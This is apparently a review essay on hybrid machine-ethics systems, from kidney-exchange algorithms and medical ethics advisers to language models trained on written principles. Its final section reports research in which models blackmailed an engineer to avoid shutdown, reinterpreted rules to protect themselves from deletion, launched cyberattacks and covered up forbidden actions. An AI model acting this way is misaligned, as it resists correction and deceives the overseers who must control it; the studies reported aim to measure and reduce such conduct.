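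Contradictory judgements are a problem for both. A statistical model can treat them as noise, but no logical rule can fit two identical cases with opposite answers. GenEth detects such a pair and asks the ethicist for a feature that distinguishes the cases, or for a finer scale. This helps when the ethicist has overlooked something, but when two ethicists simply disagree, it may encourage them to invent a difference. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. In their system, if one judge ranked rescuing above waiting and another ranked waiting above rescuing, each rule would defeat the other and neither duty would bind the robot.

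When a case combines known features in a new way, the Andersons' rules may give an answer without any sign that it is a guess, as with the patient who would suffer harm but lose no quality of life. The robot picks at random between duties that nobody has ranked, which would be hard to defend to a patient's family. When a case has a new feature, such as the wish of Hans's son to say goodbye, neither system can take it into account until someone adds it.

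Once the fact is available, the robot's method can learn from a single complaint, but it may generalize too far. Suppose an adviser built this way recommends withdrawing treatment at once, to spare Hans suffering and free his bed for another patient. A nurse objects that it should have waited for his son. The update ranks waiting for relatives above both of the adviser's reasons, and the adviser would apply that ranking to the next patient too, even one in severe pain.

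## Putting fixed rules around a learned part

The designers could add a fixed rule to keep the adviser from making a patient in severe pain wait for relatives. The robot's shield also blocks actions, but it is based on duties the robot learns rather than on a rule people write.

Designs differ in how much of a decision depends on the learned part. In one proposal for kidney exchange, a rule settles most of each decision and learned weights only break ties. Another proposal takes its moral tests from philosophy and uses data to check facts. In a third, a model estimates the quantities needed to apply several moral theories.

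### Whom people would give a kidney

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap, so that each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. Larger cycles also work, and an altruistic donor with no patient of her own can start a chain. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at once, because otherwise a donor could back out after his own patient received a kidney. Exchanges therefore limit cycles to a few pairs, typically two to four.

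Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too hard for a person, so kidney exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms. Most give each possible transplant a weight and search for the set of non-overlapping cycles and chains with the largest total weight. Committees set these weights, often by methods that outsiders cannot follow. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) instead estimated weights from the public's choices. They present this as a proof of concept for a hybrid approach and advise against using their estimates in a real exchange.

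The team first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. The team dropped attributes that the American exchange already uses, such as medical compatibility, and kept only categories that more people approved than rejected. Age came first, with 80 people for and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). The team used only these three, as the next category, having dependants, had much less support (18 to 5).

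This screen is weaker than it looks because criminal record passed it by 9 to 4 and contribution to society by 7 to 3. The team left them out only because few people had mentioned them. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count. Most people did not accept race as a criterion, so the team kept it out of the patient descriptions and the model could not learn to use it directly.

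A second group of 289 people chose between fictional patients who differed in the three remaining respects. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. These differences made eight profiles, and each person judged all 28 possible pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices. The survey took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds a choice. Unlike interviews such as those in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), it did not let people explain their choices.

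The Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as a contest between two players and gives every profile a score, *p*:

*P*(*i* chosen over *j*) = *p*(*i*) / [*p*(*i*) + *p*(*j*)]

This is a logit model written with *p* in place of exp(*V*). Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest score to 1.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
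| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The top profile scores about four times as much as the second, so the model predicts that 81% of people would prefer the first patient, since 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 0.81. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not mean saving her is four times as important. An exchange that added up these scores would save her rather than seven other patients, one of each remaining profile, because her score is 1 and theirs total only 0.48.

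### Breaking ties among the largest matchings

Freedman and colleagues prevent this with a fixed rule, which they apply by running the algorithm twice. The first run ignores the scores and finds *Q*, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. The second run picks the matching with the highest total score among those that include at least *Q* patients.

Two small cases, adapted from their diagrams, show how the rule works. In the first, Ann has blood type A and her donor has type B. Ben and Carla both have type B, and their donors have type A. Ann can swap with Ben or with Carla, but Ben and Carla cannot swap with each other. Two patients receive kidneys either way, so *Q* is 2 for both swaps and the algorithm compares their total scores. Ann's score is in both totals, so only Ben's and Carla's scores affect the choice. If Ben is a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily (0.103)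 and Carla is a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank (0.070), the algorithm chooses Ben.

In the second case, Dana has type AB and her donor has type O, but her antibodies rule out her own donor's kidney. She can join a cycle of three with Emil (type O, donor A) and Farah (type A, donor AB), or swap with Gita (type O, donor AB). Suppose Gita has the top profile and Emil and Farah have the bottom one. Leaving out Dana, who receives a kidney either way, the swap scores 1.000 and the cycle scores 0.006, so scores alone would favour Gita. But the first run sets *Q* at 3, so the second run excludes the swap, and Emil and Farah receive kidneys.

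The rule therefore stops the public's preferences from reducing the number of transplants in any round of matching. Freedman and colleagues adopted it because they never asked survey respondents whether one patient of a favoured kind should come before two others. But the second run also relies on comparisons that the survey did not cover. With the published scores, a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile outscore two patients with the second profile, by 1.003 to 0.473. The team also tried evenly spaced scores that kept the same ranking, from 1 for the top profile to 0.993 for the bottom. With those, the two second-ranked patients win, by 1.998 to 1.993. Respondents chose only between single patients, so their answers do not show which pair they would prefer.

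Such cases seem to be rare in practice. The team simulated an exchange in which pairs arrived and left daily and half of the proposed matches fell through, and ran each version 20 times over five simulated years. The evenly spaced scores produced almost the same results as the originals, so the results depended almost entirely on how the profiles were ranked rather than on the distances between them.

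Using the ranking at all made a large difference to some patients, although about 62% of pairs found a match with or without it. The standard algorithm, which breaks ties arbitrarily, matched every profile at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of this change affected the pairs that are hardest to match, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. For an elderly heavy drinker with type O blood, tie-breaking could determine whether he ever gets a kidney.

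Breaking ties with the same survey also ignores how much people disagree. The model estimates that 40% of people would give the kidney to Carla, but patients like her lose every such tie to patients like Ben. A weighted lottery would reflect the split better, though some people would find it worse to leave the decision to chance.

Maximising the number of transplants is itself a moral choice. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) describes an alternative called weighted fairness, which helps highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. It multiplies the weight of any transplant to such a patient by 1 + γ, where policymakers choose γ. If every transplant otherwise counts as 1 and γ is 1.5, a transplant to a highly sensitised patient counts as 2.5 and can displace two others. Freedman and colleagues' rule never allows one transplant to displace two, however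 much weight the one is given. It would choose Emil and Farah over Gita even if they would each gain one year of life and she would gain forty. Philosophers call such an ordering a lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues note in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) that critics often object to lexical priorities because they rule out trade-offs between moral considerations.

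### From what people judge to what is right

Most people would give the kidney to Ben, but that does not show that he should have it. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, make this objection to any system that takes its ethics from human judgements. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises, such as "many people find deception unethical", to a moral conclusion such as "lying is unethical". Data about behaviour can also be bad. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users, and soon produced racist and misogynistic posts because some users had sent it such messages.

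Kim and colleagues accept that the argument becomes valid if a designer adds the missing premise, that machines ought to share our values, but they ask what justifies that premise. Choosing better people to learn from does not answer the question, since someone must first decide whose judgements are better. They also doubt that professional ethicists are better judges, citing experiments in which irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, swayed philosophers' verdicts as well as other people's. Using a learned system to produce the principles for checking its own training data would be circular.

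The argument is sound, but it requires less than it may seem to. Freedman and colleagues could defend the premise that a public exchange should follow public preferences to break ties when the number of transplants is the same. This premise is about who has the authority to decide, and doesn't imply that Ben deserves a kidney more than Carla. It needs limits, since few people would accept breaking ties by race even if the public preferred it. In the kidney study, the limits on which attributes to use came from another survey, so they need to be justified too.

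### Turning a principle into a factual question

Kim and colleagues propose taking the principles from philosophy and using learning only to supply facts. Their three principles are generalisation, maximising total well-being and respect for autonomy. Generalisation is Hooker and Kim's earlier consistency test, which descends from Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow. For example, a shoplifter takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test.

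To make this precise, they write an agent's plan as

*C*(*a*) ⇒ₐ *A*(*a*)

which means that agent *a* regards the reasons *C* as justifying the action *A*. The plan passes the test only if

◇ₐ *P*[ ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ]

The part in square brackets combines three conditions: every agent *x* has the same plan, agent *a*'s reasons still hold, and *a* carries out the action. *P* means that all this is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe it.

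One of Kim and colleagues' examples is the software that controls an ambulance. Let *C* be "the ambulance can arrive sooner by using its siren and lights" and *A* be "use the siren and lights". Substituting these into the formula gives what they call a test proposition: it is rational to believe that sirens and lights would still speed up ambulances if every ambulance used them on every trip, emergency or not. The plan is ethical only if this proposition is true, and ethics cannot establish that without a study of how drivers behave. If most drivers would start to ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

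The example shows how opinions can be used as evidence without being used to determine what is right. A survey of drivers matters here because it predicts how they would react, while their views on whether constant sirens are morally acceptable would not matter. In the Amsterdam life-support model, by contrast, doctors' choices are taken as the right answer.

But the facts may be hard to get. No city has ambulances that use their sirens on every trip, so a model would have to extrapolate from places where drivers hear sirens more often than usual. The result also depends on the wording of the reasons. If the plan is to use the siren when it saves time and a patient's life is at risk, universal adoption would change little and the plan passes. Kim and colleagues require the agent to state the most general reasons she believes justify the action, but a programmer has to decide what those are.

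The test can also leave out facts that a model is good at estimating. In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. Under the autonomy principle, a driver may not act in a way that she must believe is incompatible with someone else's ethical plans. Failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, all of which require him to survive. Braking might not cause a crash, so it is compatible with the plans of the driver behind, "even if this is improbable". The first driver must therefore brake. The verdict would be the same if a model estimated that braking had a 95% chance of killing the driver behind, because the principle requires only that the plans could be compatible. Comparing well-being cannot correct the verdict either, since Kim and colleagues compare the well-being only of plans that pass the other two tests.

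The article offers no working system or experiment. Its proposed hybrid would also need a rule-based program for every ethically relevant decision, because the tests apply to explicit plans with stated reasons.

### Several theories, with learned estimates

Kim and colleagues chose their principles without trying to prove them correct. Song and Yeung, in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, doubt that anyone can prove this, and would program rival moral theories into the same system. One rule might pick the option with the highest expected well-being, and another might accept any option whose possible outcomes are all good enough. A third, called maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Others might forbid acts such as harming an innocent person. Machine learning estimates the quantities these rules need, such as the probability of each outcome, and ordinary code applies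 the rules.

Under one proposed principle for selecting rules, the system activates a rule if and only if all the morally relevant information for that rule is available or easy to obtain and calculate. Maximising well-being requires probabilities and a numerical value for every outcome, whereas maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst.

This method can leave moral disagreement unresolved, although Song and Yeung claim that it handles disagreement better than committing to one theory. The availability of information is also not a moral reason for preferring a theory. Suppose Hans's family values a good recovery at 5, death at 0 and survival with unacceptable disabilities at −1. Under maximin, treatment should be withdrawn because continuing could lead to the worst of these outcomes. Then a prediction model estimates a 30% chance of a good recovery and a 70% chance of survival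 with unacceptable disabilities. The expected value of continuing is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, which is better than 0, so treatment should continue under the rule of maximising well-being. The system now has the information for both rules, and the principle of selection provides no way to choose between them.

They admit that active rules can conflict, but expect this to be uncommon. They argue that many of the theories agree in most cases, and that real situations rarely provide the information needed to maximise well-being. They repeat the second point when discussing an autonomous weapon that might sacrifice a few civilians to save many soldiers. However, the learned part of their system is meant to supply this information. The better it works, the more often the system will activate the rule to maximise well-being, and their argument depends on that rule rarely being active.

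Song and Yeung's claim about opacity is more convincing. Purely learned systems can reach a verdict for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. In the pluralist system, a user could at least see which moral rule was active and what numbers went into it, although not how the model arrived at those numbers. Song and Yeung think the gain in effectiveness justifies the remaining opacity. This is reasonable for a number such as the chance of surviving a month, which doctors can check against later outcomes. It is less reasonable for the value of life with a severe disability, because that number is a moral judgement, and if a model estimates it, part of the moral reasoning is hidden again. The learned part also doesn't have to be opaque. The Andersons' method learns rules that are short enough to read, even though Song and Yeung object that it makes the order of duties depend on unknown parameters.

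Like Kim and colleagues, they describe a design and report no tests. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) avoid having to select a single ethical theory by representing moral reasoning as a distribution over several. Yeung and Song (2025), in *Resetting Machine Ethics*, have since moved away from theories of this kind. They argue that machine ethics may be biased towards theories that are easy to write as rules, and suggest that a machine with a well-defined function is ethically good if it performs that function skilfully.

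### A fixed rule on refusal

A fixed rule to prevent METHAD's early mistake on refusals would come after the learned calculation:

recommendation = 0 if the patient is competent and refuses; otherwise, the learned score

In version 1 of the small invented network, the rule changes the score for the refused helpful treatment from 0.86 to 0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The network had already answered the other five cases correctly, so the network and rule together get all six right. A fixed rule can apply only to refusals, whereas a larger weight on the patient's wishes, as in version 2, also affects requests.

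The weakness appears when competence has degrees, as on METHAD's four-level scale. In the next table, a patient refuses a helpful treatment, and each step up in competence adds a third of the refusal's full weight. The last column shows version 3 of the network, the best of the three, without a fixed rule.

| Patient's capacity | Version 1 alone | Version 1, rule covers full capacity | Version 1, rule covers moderate and full capacity | Version 3 alone |
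|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Marginal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Moderate | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Full | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

With the rule in place, the recommendation for a moderately capable patient is either a firm yes or an absolute no, depending on where the designers put the cut-off. Version 3's recommendations change more gradually, as many ethicists would want. But Version 3 learned to follow patients' refusals from its training, and there is no guarantee that it would still follow them in new cases.

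### Exceptions and conflicts

The rule on refusal is among the most secure in medical ethics, but it may still need exceptions. Meier discusses a woman who is 36 weeks pregnant and refuses a caesarean section that she needs because of a complication. If the refusal endangered only her, her autonomy would settle the matter. Because it also endangers the baby, he thinks the duty to prevent harm may override her autonomy. Many doctors and ethicists disagree and would let her decide. Designers take a side in this dispute whether they write the exception into the rule or leave it out. An exception for danger to others would also need a threshold for how likely and serious the danger must be, which brings back the weighing that the rule was supposed to replace.

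Two fixed rules can also conflict. Suppose the software for Hans's hospital must never recommend withdrawal before the 72-hour assessment and must always follow a valid advance directive. On the second day, his daughter finds a directive in which he refuses life support in exactly this condition. The software cannot follow both rules. A weighted model would still produce an answer, though not necessarily a good one. The fever trial's protocol avoids this conflict because its writers foresaw it and included an exception for advance directives. Designers can rank their rules in advance only for the conflicts they foresee.

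### Who counts as competent

To apply the rule on refusal, someone must also judge whether the patient is competent. Doctors commonly look for four abilities, which *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments* lists in order of difficulty: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating the situation and its likely consequences, and reasoning about the recommended treatment. People can have each ability to some degree, but the rule requires a yes-or-no answer. For consent to research, *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations* describes three ways of measuring capacity: a separate score for each ability, a cut-off on a rating scale, and an expert's yes-or-no judgement. These methods may give different results for the same patient.

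Doctors do not always agree either. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) studied 195 consecutive patients on a hospital ward in Lausanne. Thirty-eight were unconscious or severely impaired, and a senior psychiatrist judged another 14 incapable of consenting. Experienced clinicians identified 57.1% of the incapable patients and 96.5% of the capable ones. If these percentages exclude the 38 unconscious or severely impaired patients, the clinicians missed six of the 14 and wrongly judged five of the other 143 incapable. A specialised questionnaire did worse, missing nine and wrongly flagging 12.

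If all these patients had refused treatment and a clinician had filled in the form, the software would have treated six refusals as binding that the psychiatrist would not have. It would also have denied five capable patients the rule's protection. The psychiatrist may have been wrong in some cases, and 14 patients are too few for a precise error rate. Still, even if the software always applies the rule correctly, the rule can fail in about one case in 14 on such a ward because of what someone entered.

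The doubtful cases are often the ones where refusal matters most. In a sample case from *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, a 79-year-old man with a previous heart attack has chest pain, and his wife calls an ambulance. He refuses all help. He knows who he is, where he is and what day it is, but he seems distressed by the pain. MedEthEx would let the crew record that he is competent but that his refusal is less than fully autonomous, and would then recommend trying again to persuade him. The simple rule has no such middle option, so his life may depend on one entry in a form.

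Kim and colleagues define autonomy without mentioning competence, but they face a similar problem. In their view, pulling a woman out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not violate her autonomy, because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming. The same reasoning seems to let doctors force a safe drug on a man who refuses it because of a false rumour that it is dangerous, since he planned to refuse only an unsafe drug. He presumably also plans to let nobody treat him without his consent, which would protect him, but then the verdict depends on which of his plans someone writes down.

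The disagreement that the rule was meant to settle can also recur in judgements about competence. *A Tough Case to Crack* describes a woman whose compulsive neck cracking puts her at risk of permanent injury or death, and who does not follow through with treatment. If anxiety prevents her from reasoning about her decision, the article recommends considering admission against her will. If she can explain her reasoning clearly, it says doctors must let her go home, however unwise her choice. It also warns that frustration with such patients can push clinicians towards paternalism. A frustrated doctor using the software could get a recommendation to treat without breaking its rule, by entering that the patient lacks capacity.

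## Language models as the learned part

Most of the systems described so far need someone to enter the case on a form, and they cannot use anything the form leaves out. A language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, can take the case as ordinary prose. The learned part can then help identify relevant details as well as weigh them. For example, it might pick out from the nurses' notes on Hans his son's wish to say goodbye, even if no designer had thought of relatives who need time to travel.

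Using a language model makes the weighing harder to check. The Amsterdam life-support model applies the same 26 published numbers to every patient, while a language model has billions of numbers, none of which stands for age or frailty. In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) also point out that posing the same dilemma to a language model twice can produce different verdicts with different reasons.

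### METHAD and ChatGPT

Meier compares METHAD, whose user enters numbers and gets a number back, with ChatGPT, whose user describes the case in words and gets a short essay.

The evidence on ChatGPT is a single test from 2023, in which Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave it the case of the woman who is 36 weeks pregnant and refuses a caesarean section. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles of principlism, including justice, which METHAD leaves out. It advised weighing the interests of the woman and the baby against the other principles, but did not recommend for or against the operation. Meier notes that companies often restrict their chatbots in ways that prevent definite ethical advice, though doctors sometimes need a definite answer.

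In Meier's view, ChatGPT handled beneficence and justice well but made grave mistakes about autonomy. It repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what her doctors thought medically best. It also treated overriding her wishes for her own sake as equivalent to overriding them for the baby's sake. As a result, it gave too little weight to a competent patient's refusal, as METHAD did at first.

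The resemblance between the two errors may be a coincidence. METHAD's error came from gaps in its training cases, but nobody can tell from one essay what caused ChatGPT's error, or whether it would have recurred with different wording. Meier also warns that one model's faults need not appear in its successors, and models have improved greatly since 2023. His comparison is more useful as a guide to what each format offers. Ethicists can inspect METHAD's weights and compare them with their own intuitions, but METHAD cannot explain its judgements in words. A chatbot can explain its answer and respond to follow-up questions, although the explanation may not give the real reasons for the answer. Meier's ideal tool would express a definite judgement as a precise number and justify it in words.

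### DecisionFlow

A system that comes close to this combination already exists. DecisionFlow, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, also apply to choosing crops and shares, makes a language model write out a scored comparison before it chooses. In the medical version, the user states a principle, such as saving as many lives as possible. The model then works through four steps:

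1. It lists the options, the attributes that matter, and how each option stands on each attribute.
2. It gives each attribute a weight between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the principle, and discards those that fall below a cut-off of 0.3.
3. It turns the remaining descriptions into numbers and adds them up, so that an option's score is Σ weight × value.
4. It chooses the option with the highest score among those that the constraints allow, and explains the choice.

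In one of the published examples, a paramedic at the scene of a bombing can save only one of two people. A young woman has severe fractures and may bleed to death even with treatment. The suspected bomber has minor injuries but has stopped breathing, and would almost certainly recover. The stated principle is utilitarian. The model scores each patient on medical condition and then on chance of survival:

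woman: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.625

bomber: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62

It therefore recommends treating the bomber. An ordinary step-by-step answer reached the same verdict, but partly because the bomber might give the police information that prevents other attacks. The calculation contains no such speculation. It also lets a reader see, and object to, the different weights given to survival, which are 0.85 for the woman and 0.9 for the bomber. The difference is too small to matter here, but the formula allows a separate weight for every patient, and treating patients alike seems to require the same one.

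### What the triage test measures

Chen and colleagues started from 62 published triage scenarios, had the language model GPT-4o write ten variants of each, and selected 200 by hand. The scenarios cover six principles, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (giving priority to patients who deserve it). In each scenario, one option ranks high on a principle and another ranks low, and the program's instructions specify whether to choose a high-ranking or low-ranking option. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose correctly with different methods. In the first row it had no instructions, so the figures show its own preferences.

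| Method | High option | Low option | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 85.5% | 14.5% | 50.0% |
| Instructions, immediate answer | 88.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% |
| Instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 87.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| Instructions, majority of three answers | 89.0% | 49.5% | 69.3% |
| Instructions, DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% | 79.3% |

Merely stating a principle had little effect. GPT-4o chose the low option 14.5% of the time without instructions and 22% of the time when told to choose it. DecisionFlow raised this to 68%, apparently because it makes the model apply the principle to each attribute in turn. But the benefit depends on the model. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionFlow averaged 64.4%, and taking the majority of three ordinary answers did nearly as well, at 64.0%.

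These figures measure how well the models follow the stated principle, whatever it is. Under "low fairness", for example, the answer counted as correct may be to treat a patient of high social status first. A hospital would want software that follows its principles, but the hospital itself would have to get those principles right.

The result is also sensitive to the cut-off. DecisionFlow's average falls to 59.5% with a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and to 61.5% with 0.5. Both are worse than taking the majority of three answers. Chen and colleagues don't mention using separate scenarios to choose the cut-off, so the average on new cases would probably be lower than 79%.

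A cut-off is also a questionable way to treat minor moral considerations. Suppose the model identifies three considerations that the form missed, the journey of Hans's son, the daughter's distress and the family's religion, and gives each a weight of 0.25. DecisionFlow would discard all three, although together they could outweigh a single consideration with a weight of 0.7.

Another experiment separates noticing attributes from weighing them. The small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.4% when it did everything. The average rose to 76.5% when GPT-4o did the weighing and made the choice using Qwen's list of attributes. Having GPT-4o make the list too added less than three points, so weighing was the harder task on these scenarios. But each scenario is only a paragraph long and contains mostly relevant facts. In a nurse's notes on Hans, the son's journey would be harder to notice among temperatures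 and drug doses.

Three people checked 80 of DecisionFlow's answers across all its subjects and found that the scoring and filtering step failed most often. Chen and colleagues also describe mistakes at other steps. In a scenario about continuing care for existing patients, the model left out that one patient was ready for surgery, although the right answer depended on it. In another scenario, it calculated scores of 1.26 and 1.17 for two strategies and recommended the second, a mistake ordinary code would not make. The language model also identifies and applies DecisionFlow's constraints itself, so they are not fixed rules, and a fixed rule on refusals would need separate code.

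### BAIA, an adviser on paper

The evidence for other designs is thinner. Dutta Roy (2025), in *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, describes an adviser for hospital ethics teams but does not test it. BAIA would start by gathering medical facts, information about the patient's preferences and quality of life, and interviews with relatives and staff. It would then look for a similar past case and draw a "mattering map" of what the patient and family care about most. After weighing the principles of principlism, it would simulate each option's possible outcomes. It could also consult other programs, including METHAD.

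Dutta Roy discusses two published cases. In the first, the family of a 68-year-old man with a heart attack, a stroke and multiple organ failure wanted doctors to do everything possible. The hospital asked a court for permission to withhold resuscitation and other treatments if he deteriorated, and the court refused. The second case concerns 22-month-old conjoined twins, one of whom depended on her sister's circulation and was not expected to survive separation.

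Unlike METHAD, BAIA is designed to draw on the patient's life story and on close comparison with earlier cases. But Dutta Roy never states what BAIA would recommend in either case, so a reader cannot judge whether these additions would improve the advice. METHAD might not help with the first case either, since demands for futile treatment are among the disputes it handles worst. Dutta Roy asserts that BAIA would reduce clinicians' moral distress but leaves measuring this to future work.

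### Twenty steps towards equilibrium

Kim and Ahn built an adviser called the Cognitive–Reflective Equilibration Architecture (CREA). It follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two support each other. CREA turns this into a procedure of up to 20 steps. A language model first gives an immediate judgement and compares it with relevant ethical principles. If the judgement and principles agree, the model goes straight to a final review. Otherwise it considers alternatives, writes counterarguments and scores the reasons for and against each candidate judgement. It adopts a candidate if the score for it exceeds the score against it by at least 30 points. If no candidate meets that threshold, the model makes a further adjustment.

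The first comparison is a weak point because the same model may supply both the judgement and the interpretation of the principles. If the model has a consistent bias, the two may agree immediately, so deliberation never starts. The fuller versions of CREA reduce this risk by using models from five companies at certain steps, including the step that identifies the principles. The most elaborate version can also search a library of ethical theories and an archive of its own past cases.

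Kim and Ahn compared four versions by running each one 500 times on 20 dilemmas, half from ordinary social life and half about AI. The five models that produced the advice also scored it, and no human ethicist did. On a five-point scale, the most elaborate version scored 0.21 points higher than a single model on how well it justified its advice, and was ahead by smaller margins on consistency and fit with ethical principles. It scored 0.47 points lower on following the procedure, which left the two almost equal overall. It took 207 seconds per run, compared with 56 for the single model.

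The low score for procedure is partly an artefact of how the steps were presented. The evaluators saw all the single model's steps together but the other versions' steps one at a time, so they could not check whether a step followed from earlier ones. Dividing the work among several agents that all used the same model did not significantly improve scores on the other measures. Those scores improved when different models contributed.

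It is unclear how well these scores reflect the quality of the advice, because models may share biases from similar training data and the average scores for justification and consistency were close to the maximum. An earlier trial of the 20-step procedure suggests that models are generous markers. They gave its steps an average of 4.25 out of 5, while five human experts who assessed 25 of the runs gave 3.85. The experts also gave the final judgements an average of 3.85, which is encouraging, but the trial did not compare them with the answers a model gives without the procedure. Kim and Ahn say independent experts must validate the new system's scores before they can be taken to mean anything outside that system.

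### From collected judgements to written principles

All these advisers add a procedure to a general language model. Another approach is to train the model itself to make moral judgements. Delphi, a research system from 2021, did this bottom-up and on a very large scale, learning from the Commonsense Norm Bank. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes the bank as about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Its compilers offered it as a record of what the participants thought, not as a standard of what is right. The bank includes material meant to counter prejudice, but training on it did not eliminate Delphi's social bias.

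Later models may need less teaching. Alizadeh and colleagues removed the human answers from 2,024 Norm Bank items. They had four openly available models search for a set of true-or-false answers in which each was predictable from the others and none contradicted another. At least 81% of the resulting answers matched the human ones. Models trained on their own answers did about as well as those trained on the human answers, and sometimes slightly better.

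This suggests that language models learn much of common moral opinion from ordinary text, although they may also have been trained on parts of the Norm Bank, which draws on older public collections. It does not show that the opinions are right, since prejudices can also be consistent with each other. The method worked less well on questions about which outcome is better, where two of the models got only 60% right and guessing would get 50%.

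If a model already contains most common moral opinions, adding more examples of them may matter less than specifying which ones should guide it. Developers now do this with written principles. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call it a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company intends, and write that it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic may add guidelines on specific matters such as medical advice. It wants Claude to put these above general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution.

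A model trained this way is a hybrid in the same sense as METHAD, because people state the principles and training determines how strongly each one affects an answer. The model may still fail to apply a principle in a situation unlike any in its training, because training does not turn the principle into a fixed rule.

### Whether the training carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training still work in unfamiliar situations. Their main tests are fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, acted unethically in these dilemmas after different kinds of extra training. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

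| Extra training | Amount of text | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusals to act unethically in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss the ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More refusals that discuss the ethics | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the training shown in the last row, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This improved the model's own conduct by the same amount as training on 28 times more text about situations like the test, and it led to better results on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to the test, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test but misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in very different situations.

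Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer in the training data to fit the relevant part of the constitution. After training on advice without this rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

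The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related experiment that helps explain why reasons matter. Chloe Li's team first trained two identical models on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, by pro-American values for one model and by affordability for the other. The team then taught both models the same preferences. Afterwards, the first model leaned towards pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. A stated reason might also have shown which of two rules the Andersons' program should have drawn from its four cases.

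Li's team also tested the method on two versions of Qwen, an open model, using dilemmas about being shut down. Harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one version and from 68% to 5% in the other. Written principles that explained their purpose generalised better than bare rules. The models sometimes reinterpreted bare rules to excuse harm, for example by treating a rule against irreversible actions as forbidding their own deletion.

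Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey states in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey also mentions recent misconduct by Claude and other systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

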